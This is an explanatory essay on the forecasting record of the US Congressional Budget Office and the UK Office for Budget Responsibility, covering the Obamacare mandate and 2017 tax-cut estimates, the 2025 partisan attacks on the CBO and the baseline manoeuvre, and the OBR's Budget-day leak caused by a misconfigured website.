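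In December 2017 Congress removed the penalties, starting in 2019, and left most of the rest of Obamacare alone. This was as close to an experiment as health policy usually gets. The CBO's estimates of the effect had already begun to fall:

| Date of CBO estimate | More people uninsured after repeal |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | 16 million in 2026 |
| November 2017 | 4 million in 2019, 13 million in 2027 |
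| May 2018 | 3 million in 2019, 8.5 million in 2027 |
| May 2019 | 7 million in 2021 |

The May 2018 figures come from HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won’t be as bad for insurance coverage*, and the last figure comes from The Fiscal Times' *Federal Subsidies for Insured People Under Age 65 Will Total $737 Billion* (2019). The government's actuaries thought even these were too high. They estimated the effect at 2.5 million people in 2019 and fewer after that, with no effect on Medicaid.

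The CBO had assumed that some people would buy insurance to avoid the mandate's penalty, and that other motives, such as a wish to obey the law, amplified this financial effect. It had little evidence of how large the amplification was. In its November 2017 estimate, *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate*, the CBO said it was working on better methods, which would probably produce smaller effects on both coverage and the deficit. It published the old numbers anyway because the work was unfinished and Congress was about to act. The CBO was honest about this, but Congress then wrote a tax law around a $338 billion saving that the office already expected to revise downwards.

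The number of uninsured people did rise when the penalties ended. The Census Bureau's larger survey found an increase from 28.6 million in 2018 to 29.6 million in 2019, according to CBPP's *Uninsured Rate Rose Again in 2019, Further Eroding Earlier Progress*. A separate health survey found a bigger increase, from 9.4% of the population to 10.3%, or roughly 3 million people, though it had changed its questionnaire that year. A third survey showed a fall, but the Census Bureau advised against using it because the pandemic had disrupted interviews.

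None of these changes reflects the effect of the mandate alone. CBPP lists other policies that were reducing coverage at the time, including extra Medicaid paperwork, cuts to enrolment help and rules that frightened immigrants away from public programmes. Falling unemployment was increasing coverage. The number of uninsured people rose by 1 to 3 million from all causes, which suggests that the CBO's forecast of 4 million was too high for 2019, though not wildly so.

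The evidence against the CBO's long-run figure is indirect, because the pandemic and larger subsidies soon obscured any effect of the mandate, but it is fairly strong. Some of it comes from *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a review by two CBO analysts of published studies on why people take up insurance (Hong and Hopkins, 2026). The review classed the mandate's nonfinancial effect, the same amplification the CBO had relied on in 2017, as "very small", meaning less than one percentage point of take-up.

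The penalty itself probably did matter to some people. A study by the economist Aparna Soni, as described by American University, compared states before and after repeal and found that people in states without their own mandate became 24% more likely to lose their insurance. The study excluded people with the lowest incomes, and the 24% is a relative increase in a rate that may have been small. Brookings also published evidence that the mandate had increased coverage among people who earned too much to qualify for subsidies.

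The CBO also expected marketplace premiums to rise as healthy people left. AJMC, a medical journal, reported in 2018 that the CBO expected a 15% increase for benchmark plans. Instead, marketplace premiums fell for 2019, as Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2018) noted. But more importantly, the CBO correctly predicted in November 2017 that markets would stay stable in almost all of the country. Many economists and insurers had predicted a "death spiral", in which rising premiums drive out healthy customers until the market collapses.

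In 2025 the Washington Examiner argued that the CBO had got even the direction wrong, because private coverage grew by 3 million and Medicaid by 10 million after the repeal. But Medicaid enrolment first fell, by 2.4 million between December 2017 and December 2019, according to CBPP. It grew afterwards, when the pandemic put people out of work and Congress paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled.

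### Estimates that nobody can check

When a bill passes, analysts have to infer what would have happened without it, as they did with the mandate. Nobody can observe the effects that sponsors and the CBO disagreed about if the bill fails, so there is no outcome to compare with the forecast that the House bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured in 2026, or with the forecasts for the Senate bills.

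In its September 2017 baseline, the CBO forecast that 30 million people under 65 would be uninsured in 2018, and the actual figure was 29 million. It expected 11 million people in the marketplaces and 157 million in employer plans, and the actual numbers were 10 million and 160 million. Its largest spending error was for Medicaid, which it overestimated by $15 billion, or about 5%. These forecasts were close, but they were easy to get right because the CBO made them only three months before the year began, and little changes in that time.

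The insurance mandate offers a partial check on the rest of the forecasts. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* compared the 14 million first-year coverage losses in the House bill's score with the 3 million in the CBO's 2018 baseline, and questioned how much effect the mandate had ever had. The two figures cover slightly different policies, but repealing the mandate was the main cause of the losses in both. Part of the difference arose because the CBO had decided that people would react to repeal more slowly than it first thought, and it included that change in its estimates only after the repeal effort ended in September 2017.

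The coverage losses in the 2017 scores were therefore probably too large, as the White House had complained, but it is impossible to say by how much. The bills would also have cut Medicaid and subsidies deeply, and even the Washington Examiner, in attacking the mandate estimates, conceded that any CBO analysis would probably have shown large losses. The error hurt Republicans in the summer, but it also inflated the estimated savings, which helped them with the tax bill in December.

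### Bias and imprecision

Critics often confuse forecasts that miss by a lot, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with forecasts that keep missing in the same direction. Two averages distinguish these problems. The mean error averages the errors with their plus and minus signs, so misses in opposite directions cancel. If it is far from zero, the forecasts are biased. The mean absolute error ignores the signs, so it shows the size of a typical miss.

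Suppose two forecasters each predict tax revenue for five years. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

| Year | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | +1% |
| 2 | −5% | +3% |
| 3 | +4% | +2% |
| 4 | −7% | +1% |
| 5 | +2% | +3% |
| Mean error | 0% | +2% |
| Mean absolute error | 4.8% | 2% |

Forecaster A is imprecise but unbiased. A critic could discredit A by quoting the 7% miss in year 4, but nobody could use the record to predict whether the next forecast will be too high or too low. Forecaster B is closer in four of the five years but always too high, so users can improve B's forecasts by subtracting 2%. In practice, five forecasts are too few to be sure that A is unbiased or that B is biased.

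Bias in this sense need not be political. A forecaster who is too optimistic about the economy under every government has a biased record but favours no party. To show political bias, a critic would need to show that the errors change direction depending on which party's bill is being scored, and the mandate estimates do not fit that pattern.

The CBO's revenue forecasts have been both inaccurate and biased. Its forecasts for the coming budget year have missed by an average of 4.9% since 1982, according to the CBO's evaluation of its past projections. Its forecasts for the sixth year of a projection have been 5.6% too high on average. The CBO attributes the bias to the difficulty of predicting when recessions will come. Overestimating revenue makes future deficits look smaller than they will be, which helps any Congress that wants to spend money or cut taxes.

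### Revenue after the 2017 tax cuts

The critics' other main example is the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act (TCJA), which Republicans passed in December 2017. In April 2018 the CBO estimated that the law would add $1.9 trillion to deficits over eleven years. Revenue then came in well above forecast, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Numbers Are In* concluded that the tax cuts had worked. Roll Call (2022) reported that revenue over the ten years to 2027 was on course to exceed the CBO's forecast from before the law passed by $1.7 trillion, and that the scorekeepers could not fully explain the difference.

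The cleanest test is 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic and the inflation that followed. CBO (2025) compared revenue in those years with its April 2018 forecast, which already included the tax cuts and some extra growth from them. Revenue was 99.8% of the forecast in 2018 and 99.2% in 2019. CBO (2019) reports that the 2019 forecast was $28 billion, or 0.8%, too high, compared with a mean absolute error of 5.0% in earlier years.

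In the period when the law's effect was easiest to see, the CBO slightly overestimated revenue. The Washington Examiner argues that the economy grew a percentage point faster in those two years than the CBO had predicted. If that is right, the extra growth still did not lift revenue above the forecast. In *Additional Information About the Effects of Public Law 115-97 on Revenues*, a letter to a senator, the CBO said it did not know whether the small shortfall had anything to do with the tax act, and it did not treat the close match as proof that it had judged the law correctly.

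Revenue fell sharply in 2020 and then surged. From 2018 to 2024 the government collected $28.5 trillion, compared with the $27.0 trillion the CBO had forecast in April 2018. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), the deficit campaign group that had defended the CBO in 2017, found in *Has TCJA Paid For Itself?* that revenue adjusted for inflation closely matched the forecast.

Inflation raises tax revenue even if real incomes stay the same. Suppose a worker is forecast to earn $50,000 and pay 20% of it, or $10,000, in tax. If prices and wages both turn out 10% higher than forecast, the worker earns $55,000 and pays $11,000. The government collects $1,000 more than forecast, but the $11,000 buys only what $10,000 would have bought at the forecast prices.

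Inflation raises government revenue, but it also makes the government pay more for what it buys and borrows. The CBO's revenue forecast for 2022 was about $500 billion too low, twice its usual error, mostly because it underestimated individual income taxes. According to the CBO's accuracy report for 2022, its spending forecast was also too low, by $303 billion, and slightly more than half of that was interest. Critics who count only the extra revenue leave out inflation's effect on spending.

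The critics' best figure is for corporate tax, the tax the law cut most deeply. The CBO had expected it to raise $421 billion in 2024, but it raised $529 billion, according to the Washington Examiner. That is 26% more, a much bigger gap than for total revenue. Inflation accounts for some of it, but the CBO may well have been too pessimistic about company profits or about how firms would respond to the lower rate. The CBO's own references to the "unexplained strength" of tax receipts, which Heritage collected, are consistent with that argument.

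The revenue figures do not show that the law paid for itself. The April 2018 forecast estimated that the law would reduce revenue by about $1.4 trillion by 2024, after allowing for economic growth. Immigration, new tariffs, later tax changes and pandemic spending also affected revenue, and CRFB thinks it is impossible to say exactly how much the law lost. The law almost certainly did reduce revenue, though.

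### The OBR's misses

The OBR must by law assess its own forecasts every year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the 2024-25 financial year, when the British government borrowed £152 billion. In March 2024, just before that year began, the OBR had forecast £87 billion.

The OBR's forecast was off by £65 billion despite being made so late. Almost all of the miss came from spending, which was £64 billion higher than expected. About £26 billion of that came from decisions ministers made after the forecast, chiefly to give departments more money. The OBR could not have included these because it has to forecast on stated policy. Higher inflation and interest rates added another £18 billion. The remaining £19 billion or so, which neither new policy nor the economy explains, reflects most directly on the OBR's models and judgement.

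Tax receipts came in almost exactly as forecast, but partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. The economy produced about £20 billion more tax than the OBR expected, mainly because wages rose faster, while the OBR's tax models overestimated receipts by about £20 billion.

The OBR also compared itself with the median of independent forecasts that the Treasury collects:

| What they forecast | When | OBR | Outside median | Outcome |
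|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2024 | One year ahead | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| GDP growth, 2024 | Two years ahead | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Inflation, 2024 | One year ahead | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Inflation, 2024 | Two years ahead | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Borrowing, 2024-25, share of GDP | One year ahead | 3.0% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Borrowing, 2024-25, share of GDP | Two years ahead | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

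The outside forecasters were closer in four of the six cases, and far closer on inflation two years ahead. The OBR expected the energy price shock of 2022 to fade much faster than it did. It assumed that knock-on price and wage rises would add 25% to the direct effect of higher energy prices, and later concluded that the figure was nearer 50%. All the forecasters were badly wrong on borrowing. A single year is not enough to establish who forecasts better, but these results do not support the idea that an official forecaster is more accurate than others.

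Some of the OBR's critics argue that it underrates the benefits of public spending because its fiscal multipliers, which estimate how much a change in tax or spending adds to demand, are too small and fade too quickly. The OBR's standard multiplier for public investment starts at 1, meaning that £1 billion of spending adds £1 billion to GDP, and falls to zero by the fifth year. The October 2024 Budget offered a test because it increased borrowing sharply. The OBR forecast growth of 2% for 2025, and the economy grew by 1.4%. If the multipliers had been too small, growth should have beaten the forecast, other things being equal. But American trade policy and energy prices also changed, and the OBR calls its conclusion preliminary.

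The best-supported complaint is about the OBR's forecasts of productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. British productivity growth slowed sharply after the financial crisis, and for years the OBR forecast a recovery that did not arrive. These errors mostly ran in the same direction, so they amount to a bias, and productivity largely determines how fast the tax base grows. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1%. Recent Chancellors have left so little headroom that a revision of that size can wipe out most of it. Although ministers accused the OBR of constraining them, its optimism had helped Chancellors for over a decade by letting them plan to spend money that the economy was not going to produce.

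## What happened to the Congressional Budget Office over the 2025 tax and spending law?

The argument over what the 2017 tax cuts had cost became urgent in 2025, because the cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of the year. Republicans again controlled Congress and the White House, and President Trump wanted them to extend the cuts in one reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The bill added tax breaks, including one for tips, and $350 billion for border security, deportations and national security. It cut Medicaid, food stamps and tax breaks for green energy to offset part of the cost.

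The CBO's director was Phillip Swagel, a former Bush Treasury economist who had replaced Keith Hall in 2019. Congressional leaders had reappointed him in 2023.

### The scores

The House passed its version of the bill on 22 May. On 4 June the CBO estimated that it would reduce revenue by $3.7 trillion and spending by $1.3 trillion over ten years, adding $2.4 trillion to deficits. It also estimated that 10.9 million more people would be uninsured (Mascaro, 2025, *The Budget Office says Trump's spending bill would add $2.4 trillion*). An earlier estimate, covering the changes to Medicaid and other programmes, was 8.6 million.

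| Date of score | What the CBO scored | Baseline | Effect on deficits, 2025-34 | More people uninsured in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | House bill | Current law | +$2.4 trillion | 10.9 million |
| Mid-June | House bill, dynamic score | Current law | +$2.8 trillion | not re-estimated |
| 28 June | Senate bill | Current policy | −$0.5 trillion | 11.8 million |
| 29 June | Senate bill | Current law | +$3.3 trillion | 11.8 million |
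| 21 July | Law as enacted | Current law | +$3.4 trillion | 10 million |

The dynamic score made the bill look more expensive, although supporters of tax cuts usually welcome such scores because growth brings in revenue. According to the CBO's summary, reprinted by Claremont McKenna College, growth would reduce deficits by $85 billion. But the bill would also raise interest rates, so the government would pay $441 billion more on debt already in the baseline, for a net increase in deficits of $356 billion. Neither House score in the table includes interest on the money borrowed to pay for the bill itself, which Riedl, in *Tax Bill Highlights the Collapse of GOP Policymaking*, puts at another $551 billion.

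Trump signed the final version on 4 July. CBO (2025) estimated that the enacted law would reduce revenue by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion. Interest brings the total cost to $4.1 trillion, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. The estimated coverage loss shrank in the final version because senators dropped a provision penalising states that used their own money to insure certain groups, such as undocumented immigrants, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *'One Big Beautiful Bill' to add $3.4 trillion in debt*. About 1.4 million of the 11.8 million people in the June estimate were in such state-funded programmes.

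### The campaign against the office

As in 2017, the attacks began before the CBO had scored the bill. By late April 2025 Newt Gingrich, who had wanted to abolish the CBO in 2017, was telling Fox Business viewers that it was one of three remaining "centers of resistance" to Trump, along with the news media and district judges. On 19 May The Hill reported that House Republicans were passing around talking points he had drafted. He published them as a column the next day, in which he accused the CBO of bias towards spending and against tax cuts and argued that Congress should replace it. That week a Fox Business host repeated his claim that with an honest CBO the bill would "sail through Congress".

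This chronology comes from *Fox contributor Newt Gingrich organizes MAGA attacks against Congressional Budget Office* by Media Matters, a left-leaning group that campaigns against conservative broadcasters. But in *Republicans, Quit Blaming the CBO for Those Big, Ugly Numbers*, Jessica Riedl of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also traces the campaign to Gingrich's memo. Other groups joined in, including one founded by Mike Pence, Trump's former vice president. On 30 May it sent congressional offices a memo calling the CBO "wildly inaccurate" and urging them to ignore its projections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pence group AAF tells Hill Republicans to ignore 'wildly inaccurate' CBO* (2025).

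Trump himself wrote that Democrats "controlled" the CBO and that it had deliberately forecast growth of only 1.8% a year. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said that 3% growth would bring in about $4 trillion more revenue, enough to pay for the tax bill. But the 1.8% was the CBO's forecast for the economy under existing law, and a bill's score can include only the growth that the bill causes. Hassett's 3% also included gains from artificial intelligence and deregulation, which might come whether or not the bill passed.

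An economy growing at 3% a year for ten years ends up about 12% bigger than one growing at 1.8%. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Tax Foundation, a think tank, expected the bill to make the economy 0.8% bigger, while the White House's economists predicted 4.2% to 5.2% over four years.

On 3 June, the day before the CBO published its score of the House bill, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, attacked the office's staff. She said that no CBO employee had given money to a Republican since 2000, while many had given to Democrats in every election cycle, and concluded that the office had become "partisan and political". NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a 'Partisan' Institution That Can't Be Trusted* quotes her at length.

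Even if her count was right, it covered only employees who had donated, and it could show which candidates they preferred but not whether their estimates favoured Democrats. The CBO's forecasting record on Obamacare suggests they did not. Ethics rules restrict political activity and donations by some staff, as Mascaro notes, and the law requires the CBO to hire without regard to party.

Republican leaders focused their criticism on the CBO's past forecasts. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the office "flat wrong" about revenue after the 2017 tax cuts. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, made the same case at a press conference on 4 June, which his office publicised as *Scalise Corrects Record on Faulty CBO Projections* (2025). He later cited the $1.5 trillion by which revenue had exceeded the forecast as proof that the tax cuts had roughly paid for themselves, although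 much of that money came from inflation. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina claimed that the CBO had been wrong about tax cuts in the 1930s and the 1960s, although Congress did not create the office until 1974.

### Who answered the attacks

Swagel replied on CNBC on 16 June, although CBO directors seldom defend the office on television. "I am a Republican," he said, adding that the CBO was nonpartisan and worked for the whole of Congress. His party membership undercut Trump's claim that Democrats controlled the office, but it did not answer a charge about the staff.

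Economists at conservative and libertarian think tanks gave some of the better answers when The Dispatch interviewed them for *Republicans Take Aim at the CBO's Math*. Richard Stern worked at the Heritage Foundation, which had called the CBO's Obamacare forecasts "abysmal". He believed the 2017 tax cuts had produced extra growth and revenue, but thought it unfair to say the CBO had missed them, because its 2018 forecast had included growth and come very close. Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute thought congressional scorekeepers mildly understated the benefits of tax cuts, but he called it "pure fantasy" to claim that the bill would not add to the debt.

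These economists had no obvious motive to help the bill's opponents, and they said where they thought the CBO was biased, which makes their defence more persuasive than praise from Democrats. But they had no vote in Congress, where the Republicans running the House and the Senate were leading the attack in 2025. In 2017, by contrast, the chairman of the House's tax-writing committee had publicly defended the CBO's staff while trying to pass a bill they had scored badly.

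### How the cost disappeared

Republicans could dismiss the CBO's figures on television, but they still had to satisfy the Senate's rules. The budget resolution that Congress adopted in April 2025 let the Senate Finance Committee, which wrote the tax section of the bill, add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Byrd rule also barred provisions that would add to deficits beyond those ten years. A permanent extension of the 2017 tax cuts would have broken both limits if senators had measured it against current law.

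The resolution contained a way out. It authorised the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, Lindsey Graham, to adjust the baseline for "current tax policy". House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) noticed a related clause in April and predicted how Republicans would use it. In June Graham made the adjustment. The Joint Committee on Taxation worked out the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 act, and Graham added that cost to the baseline. The CBO then scored the bill against his baseline, and also against its own:

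| Senate bill, 2025-34 | CBO's baseline (current law) | Graham's baseline (current policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −$4.5 trillion | −$0.8 trillion |
| Spending | −$1.2 trillion | −$1.3 trillion |
| Deficits | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| Tax section alone, effect on deficits | +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Tax section, deficits after 2034 | Increase | No increase |

CBO (2025) estimated that the Senate bill would reduce deficits by $508 billion relative to Graham's baseline. *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025) gives the totals relative to current law.

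Both columns describe the same bill, with the same tax rates and benefit cuts. Changing the baseline moved about $3.8 trillion of tax cuts from the bill's cost into the baseline. That left about $0.8 trillion of further tax cuts, less than the $1.3 trillion of spending cuts.

Graham did not need the CBO's agreement, because his committee's estimates are the ones that count under the Byrd rule. The CBO did the calculations he asked for and stated whose baseline it was using. On 29 June, replying to Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, Swagel (2025) confirmed in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that against the CBO's own baseline the tax section would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits and continue adding to them after 2034.

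Republicans argued that their baseline was more realistic because people were already paying the lower rates, so extending them would leave tax bills unchanged. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had applied the same reasoning to the House bill and concluded that it reduced deficits by $1.4 trillion. He called the current-law baseline the CBO's "one big gimmick" (Caldwell, 2025, *House Republicans Dispute CBO's Deficit Scoring of 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

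A better argument for the Republican side is that the official baseline does not follow current law consistently. The CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) listed the exceptions in response to Ben Cline, a Republican on the House Budget Committee. The CBO has to assume that most large spending programmes will continue after they expire, which added $1.8 trillion to projected spending over ten years. It also has to assume that Social Security and highway programmes will pay in full after their trust funds run out, which added another $1.7 trillion. Some expiring fuel and travel taxes are also assumed to continue, which added $0.4 trillion to projected revenue. On net, these assumptions added $3.1 trillion to projected deficits. A senator could fairly ask why food stamps should continue in the baseline when income-tax cuts do not.

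But Congress put those exceptions into a general law that applies under either party, and the CBO typically reports what a bill would cost without them. Graham's adjustment covered a single tax act. It also left most of the long-run cost of the individual tax cuts out of every score. Republicans had made those cuts temporary in 2017, so that year's estimate included little of their cost after 2025, and the adjustment then treated extending them as free.

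Graham did not apply the same rule to the larger Obamacare insurance subsidies that Democrats had passed. Those subsidies also expired at the end of 2025, but his list of 26 provisions left them out. At a hearing that November, Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, complained that Democrats had made the subsidies temporary, had kept the later years out of the CBO's analysis, and now wanted to renew them. His complaint was reasonable, and it applies equally to the 2017 tax cuts.

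A few Republicans objected to the manoeuvre. David Schweikert of Arizona proposed in an *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1* (2025) that the House require current-law scoring, but the House passed the Senate's text unchanged.

The bypass let the Senate make the tax cuts permanent by a simple majority, but it had much less effect on what the public read. Bloomberg led its report on the Senate bill with the $3.3 trillion estimate, and even the conservative Washington Examiner used the current-law figure for the final law in *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). In August, CBO (2025) cited its current-law score again when explaining whether the act would trigger automatic spending cuts under a separate budget law.

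### Did the Budget Committees abandon the office?

Philip Joyce, the CBO's historian, argued in June 2025 that the Budget Committees had generally defended the office against the executive branch but were now failing to do so. The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers* compares the House Budget Committee, which oversees the CBO, to a board of directors.

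Members of both parties had been warmer toward Swagel shortly before. When he won his second term, Sheldon Whitehouse, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate committee, called him "a fair arbiter" (House Budget Committee, 2023). A year later, Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House committee, told him at a hearing that "what you do is critical" (House Budget Committee, 2024).

The 2017 episode fits Joyce's argument less well. Diane Black, who then chaired the House Budget Committee, had promised hearings to the CBO's critics, and the firmest Republican defence came from other committees. Members of Congress had also already attacked the office through that year's amendments. The larger change in 2025 was that the critics were more senior. Party leaders had opposed the 2017 amendments, but now the Speaker, Mike Johnson, called the office "notorious for getting things wrong",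 and the Senate Budget Committee's chairman replaced the CBO's baseline.

The House Budget Committee questioned Swagel in November 2025, four months after the bill became law. *Top Moments* (2025), the committee's own selection of highlights, includes neither the charge that his staff were biased nor a reply to it. Arrington wanted an independent audit, which would be the first non-financial one in the CBO's 50-year history. Swagel agreed but warned that the details would matter and that the auditors would have to understand the laws that determine some of the CBO's methods. Blake Moore of Utah wanted more frequent baselines. Swagel conceded that the CBO had not published a full one since January because the tax bill had taken up so much of its time.

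These were ordinary criticisms that could improve the office. Arrington also wanted to use its work, and asked Swagel to confirm that the new law would lower health-insurance premiums, which Swagel did. In July, the CBO had estimated that the law would reduce benchmark marketplace premiums by 0.6% in 2034.

Democrats on the committee defended the office. Brendan Boyle, their senior member, thanked its staff and said they were not to blame for people losing insurance, according to House Budget Committee Democrats' *At Budget Hearing, Boyle Slams Republican Affordability and Health Care Crisis* (2025). But he was careless with its numbers, saying that 15 million people would lose coverage over the next year because of the law, when the CBO's estimate for the law was 10 million in 2034.

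Joyce was right that, at the height of the fight, the office had lost the support of the Republicans responsible for it. But "silence" describes only the Republicans, and by November the House chairman was quoting the CBO again. Some on the right shared Joyce's wider warning that a weaker CBO would leave Congress more dependent on the president. Couchman (2025), in *Further opportunities for the Congressional Budget Office to support Congress*, made a similar point to the committee on behalf of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group.

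### The tariff estimate

On the day it scored the House bill, the CBO also estimated that Trump's tariff increases, as they stood on 13 May, would reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion by 2035, or $2.8 trillion after allowing for a smaller economy. The White House liked that estimate.

The White House soon argued that anyone citing the CBO's "faulty score" of the bill must also cite the $2.8 trillion. Readers who wanted to know where the deficit was heading did need both figures, but the tariffs were not part of the bill and would raise the same money if it failed. The White House also left out that the estimate had fallen from $3.0 trillion because the CBO expected tariffs to shrink the economy. And it was relying on the CBO's ten-year revenue forecast even though it thought the CBO could not forecast revenue.

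The estimate assumed that the tariffs would stay in place for a decade. Michel told The Dispatch to take it with a "handful of salt", since Trump was using tariffs to bargain with other countries. The rates kept changing. Excluding effects on the economy, the CBO raised its estimate from $3.0 trillion to $4.0 trillion in August 2025, then cut it back to $3.0 trillion in November. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed the legal basis for much of the expected revenue. The original estimate was therefore a poor guide to actual revenue, mainly because the policy it described did not last.

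### From the breach to the succession

On 7 November 2025, during a government shutdown, the CBO confirmed that hackers had broken into its systems. *Using Shutdown as Cover, Suspected Chinese Hackers Target the Congressional Budget Office* (2025), a brief from the national-security think tank FDD, cites press reports that investigators suspected a group backed by the Chinese state. A breach is especially awkward for the CBO because committees send it unpublished drafts in confidence. If committees stopped trusting it with drafts, sponsors would learn the cost of their bills later, when the bills were harder to change.

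Two months later Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, tried to remove Swagel. On 15 January 2026 he introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), a resolution that needed only a simple majority of the House because either chamber can dismiss the director on its own. He also proposed renaming the office the "China Budget Office", a phrase he took from Trump. Mills's office, in *Congressman Cory Mills Introduces the "China Budget Act"* (2026), accused the CBO of obstructing tax cuts and military spending and of underestimating what Obamacare would cost. The resolution went to Arrington's committee, and that spring The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) listed no further action. The committee had said little in the CBO's defense in 2025, but its inaction on the resolution protected Swagel.

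The CBO also kept its funding despite the attacks. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $76.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, $1.5 million more than the office was then receiving. Its budget had been about $50 million in 2018. Senators discussed the request without a fight in April 2026 and asked him about cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). The title refers to House members' attempt to cut funding nearly in half for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

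Swagel's term ends on 3 January 2027, the day the new Congress begins. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, reports Democratic complaints that they were rushing to install an ally at the Government Accountability Office before leaving. The president nominates the head of that agency but has no formal role in choosing the CBO director. No successor to Swagel appears to have been named by early December. Swagel can stay on until congressional leaders appoint a successor, or they can reappoint him. Unless Republicans act before 3 January, the choice will fall to Democrats, who cited his estimates throughout 2025.

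## Why did a leaked forecast cost the OBR its chair, and what happened to the office afterwards?

Richard Hughes resigned as chair of the OBR on 1 December 2025 after a badly configured website let outsiders read a forecast early. The mistake was the OBR's own, but it happened during a dispute about how ministers had described that forecast, and the government's opponents suspected that ministers were glad of it. Phillip Swagel, by contrast, kept his post at the CBO through months of attacks on his estimates.

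### Rumours about the forecast

The OBR spent the summer of 2025 reviewing its productivity assumption and lowered it. James Murray, the Chancellor's deputy, told MPs that this cut expected tax receipts by £16 billion (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). Extra tax from higher wages and prices made up for much of the loss.

The OBR builds its forecast in rounds and sends each one to the Treasury. These rounds are "pre-measures", meaning they leave out policies the Chancellor is still considering. The last one reached the Treasury on 31 October and showed £4.2 billion of headroom. The public normally learns that figure on Budget day and never sees the earlier rounds.

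On 4 November the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, warned in a speech that lower productivity would mean lower tax receipts. Many people took her to mean that she would raise income tax rates and break a Labour manifesto promise. On 13 November the Financial Times reported that she had dropped the idea, and prices of gilts (British government bonds) moved sharply. Government sources then told Bloomberg that an "improved fiscal forecast" had changed the headroom by about £10 billion, according to City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings*.

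Other stories were about the OBR's own conduct, and they contradicted each other. Some suggested that it had done the government favours, others that its numbers swung so wildly that ministers could not plan. The OBR estimates the cost of government debt from market rates averaged over ten days, and one rumour was that it had moved those days to a period when rates were low. In fact it had settled the dates in July.

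The OBR could not correct any of this without revealing a confidential forecast. David Miles, one of the three people who run the office, said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the OBR instead told Treasury officials at their regular meetings that the stories were unhelpful. The officials seemed to agree, and the OBR made no formal complaint.

### Budget day

The OBR ran its own website on WordPress, a publishing system, and hired an outside web developer to help at busy times. On the morning of 26 November, staff emailed the developer the new forecast. At about 11:30, the developer began uploading files to a part of the site that everyone involved believed was private.

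The new file's name followed the same pattern as the old ones, so anyone could find it by replacing "March" with "November" in the address of the previous forecast, as Holyrood's *OBR calls in cyber expert over leaked budget analysis* reported. OBR staff knew that people could guess the address, but thought WordPress would block access to the file until they published it.

Two errors in the website's set-up defeated that protection, according to BBC (2025) coverage of the first investigation. An add-on called Download Monitor created a direct link to the file that worked without a login. The server storing the file should have blocked such direct requests, but nobody had set it up to do so.

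The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later traced the first error to an option that lets readers open documents in their browser. The add-on's instructions warned that this option would expose the file's real address. NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* could not establish who had switched it on or when, but the add-on had been on the site since at least January 2023.

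Between the previous afternoon and the upload, the site received 534 requests for the file, which was not yet there. Of these, 520 appeared to come from the same software, which tried every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time, so the NCSC concluded that they were automated. One of the internet addresses behind those requests completed the first download at 11:35. Investigators could not identify the address's owner.

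At 11:41 Reuters sent an alert that the Budget would raise taxes by £26.1 billion by 2029-30. OBR staff learned of the problem two minutes later from a journalist at another organisation, and at 11:52 Treasury officials told them which web address was exposing the file. By then so many people were visiting the site that staff struggled to get in and take it down. They put the whole site behind a password at about 12:01, but people could still open the file. The developer renamed it at 12:07 and removed it a minute later.

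By the time Reeves stood up to speak at 12:34, the BBC had reported almost the entire Budget. She called the early release "deeply disappointing" and a "serious error" (Markson, *Budget 2025*, 2025).

Traders acted on the document straight away, and gilt prices rose, according to The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress*. The leak badly embarrassed the OBR, but the reaction also showed how much investors relied on its numbers, because they did not wait for the Chancellor to confirm them.

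### From 43 downloads to 24,701

The OBR's first investigation took five days and counted 43 downloads. The NCSC had more time and better records:

| What investigators counted | OBR investigation, December 2025 | NCSC, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requests before the upload | 44 | 534 |
| Downloads of the November forecast | 43 | at least 24,701 |
| Early downloads of the March 2025 forecast | 1 | 16 |

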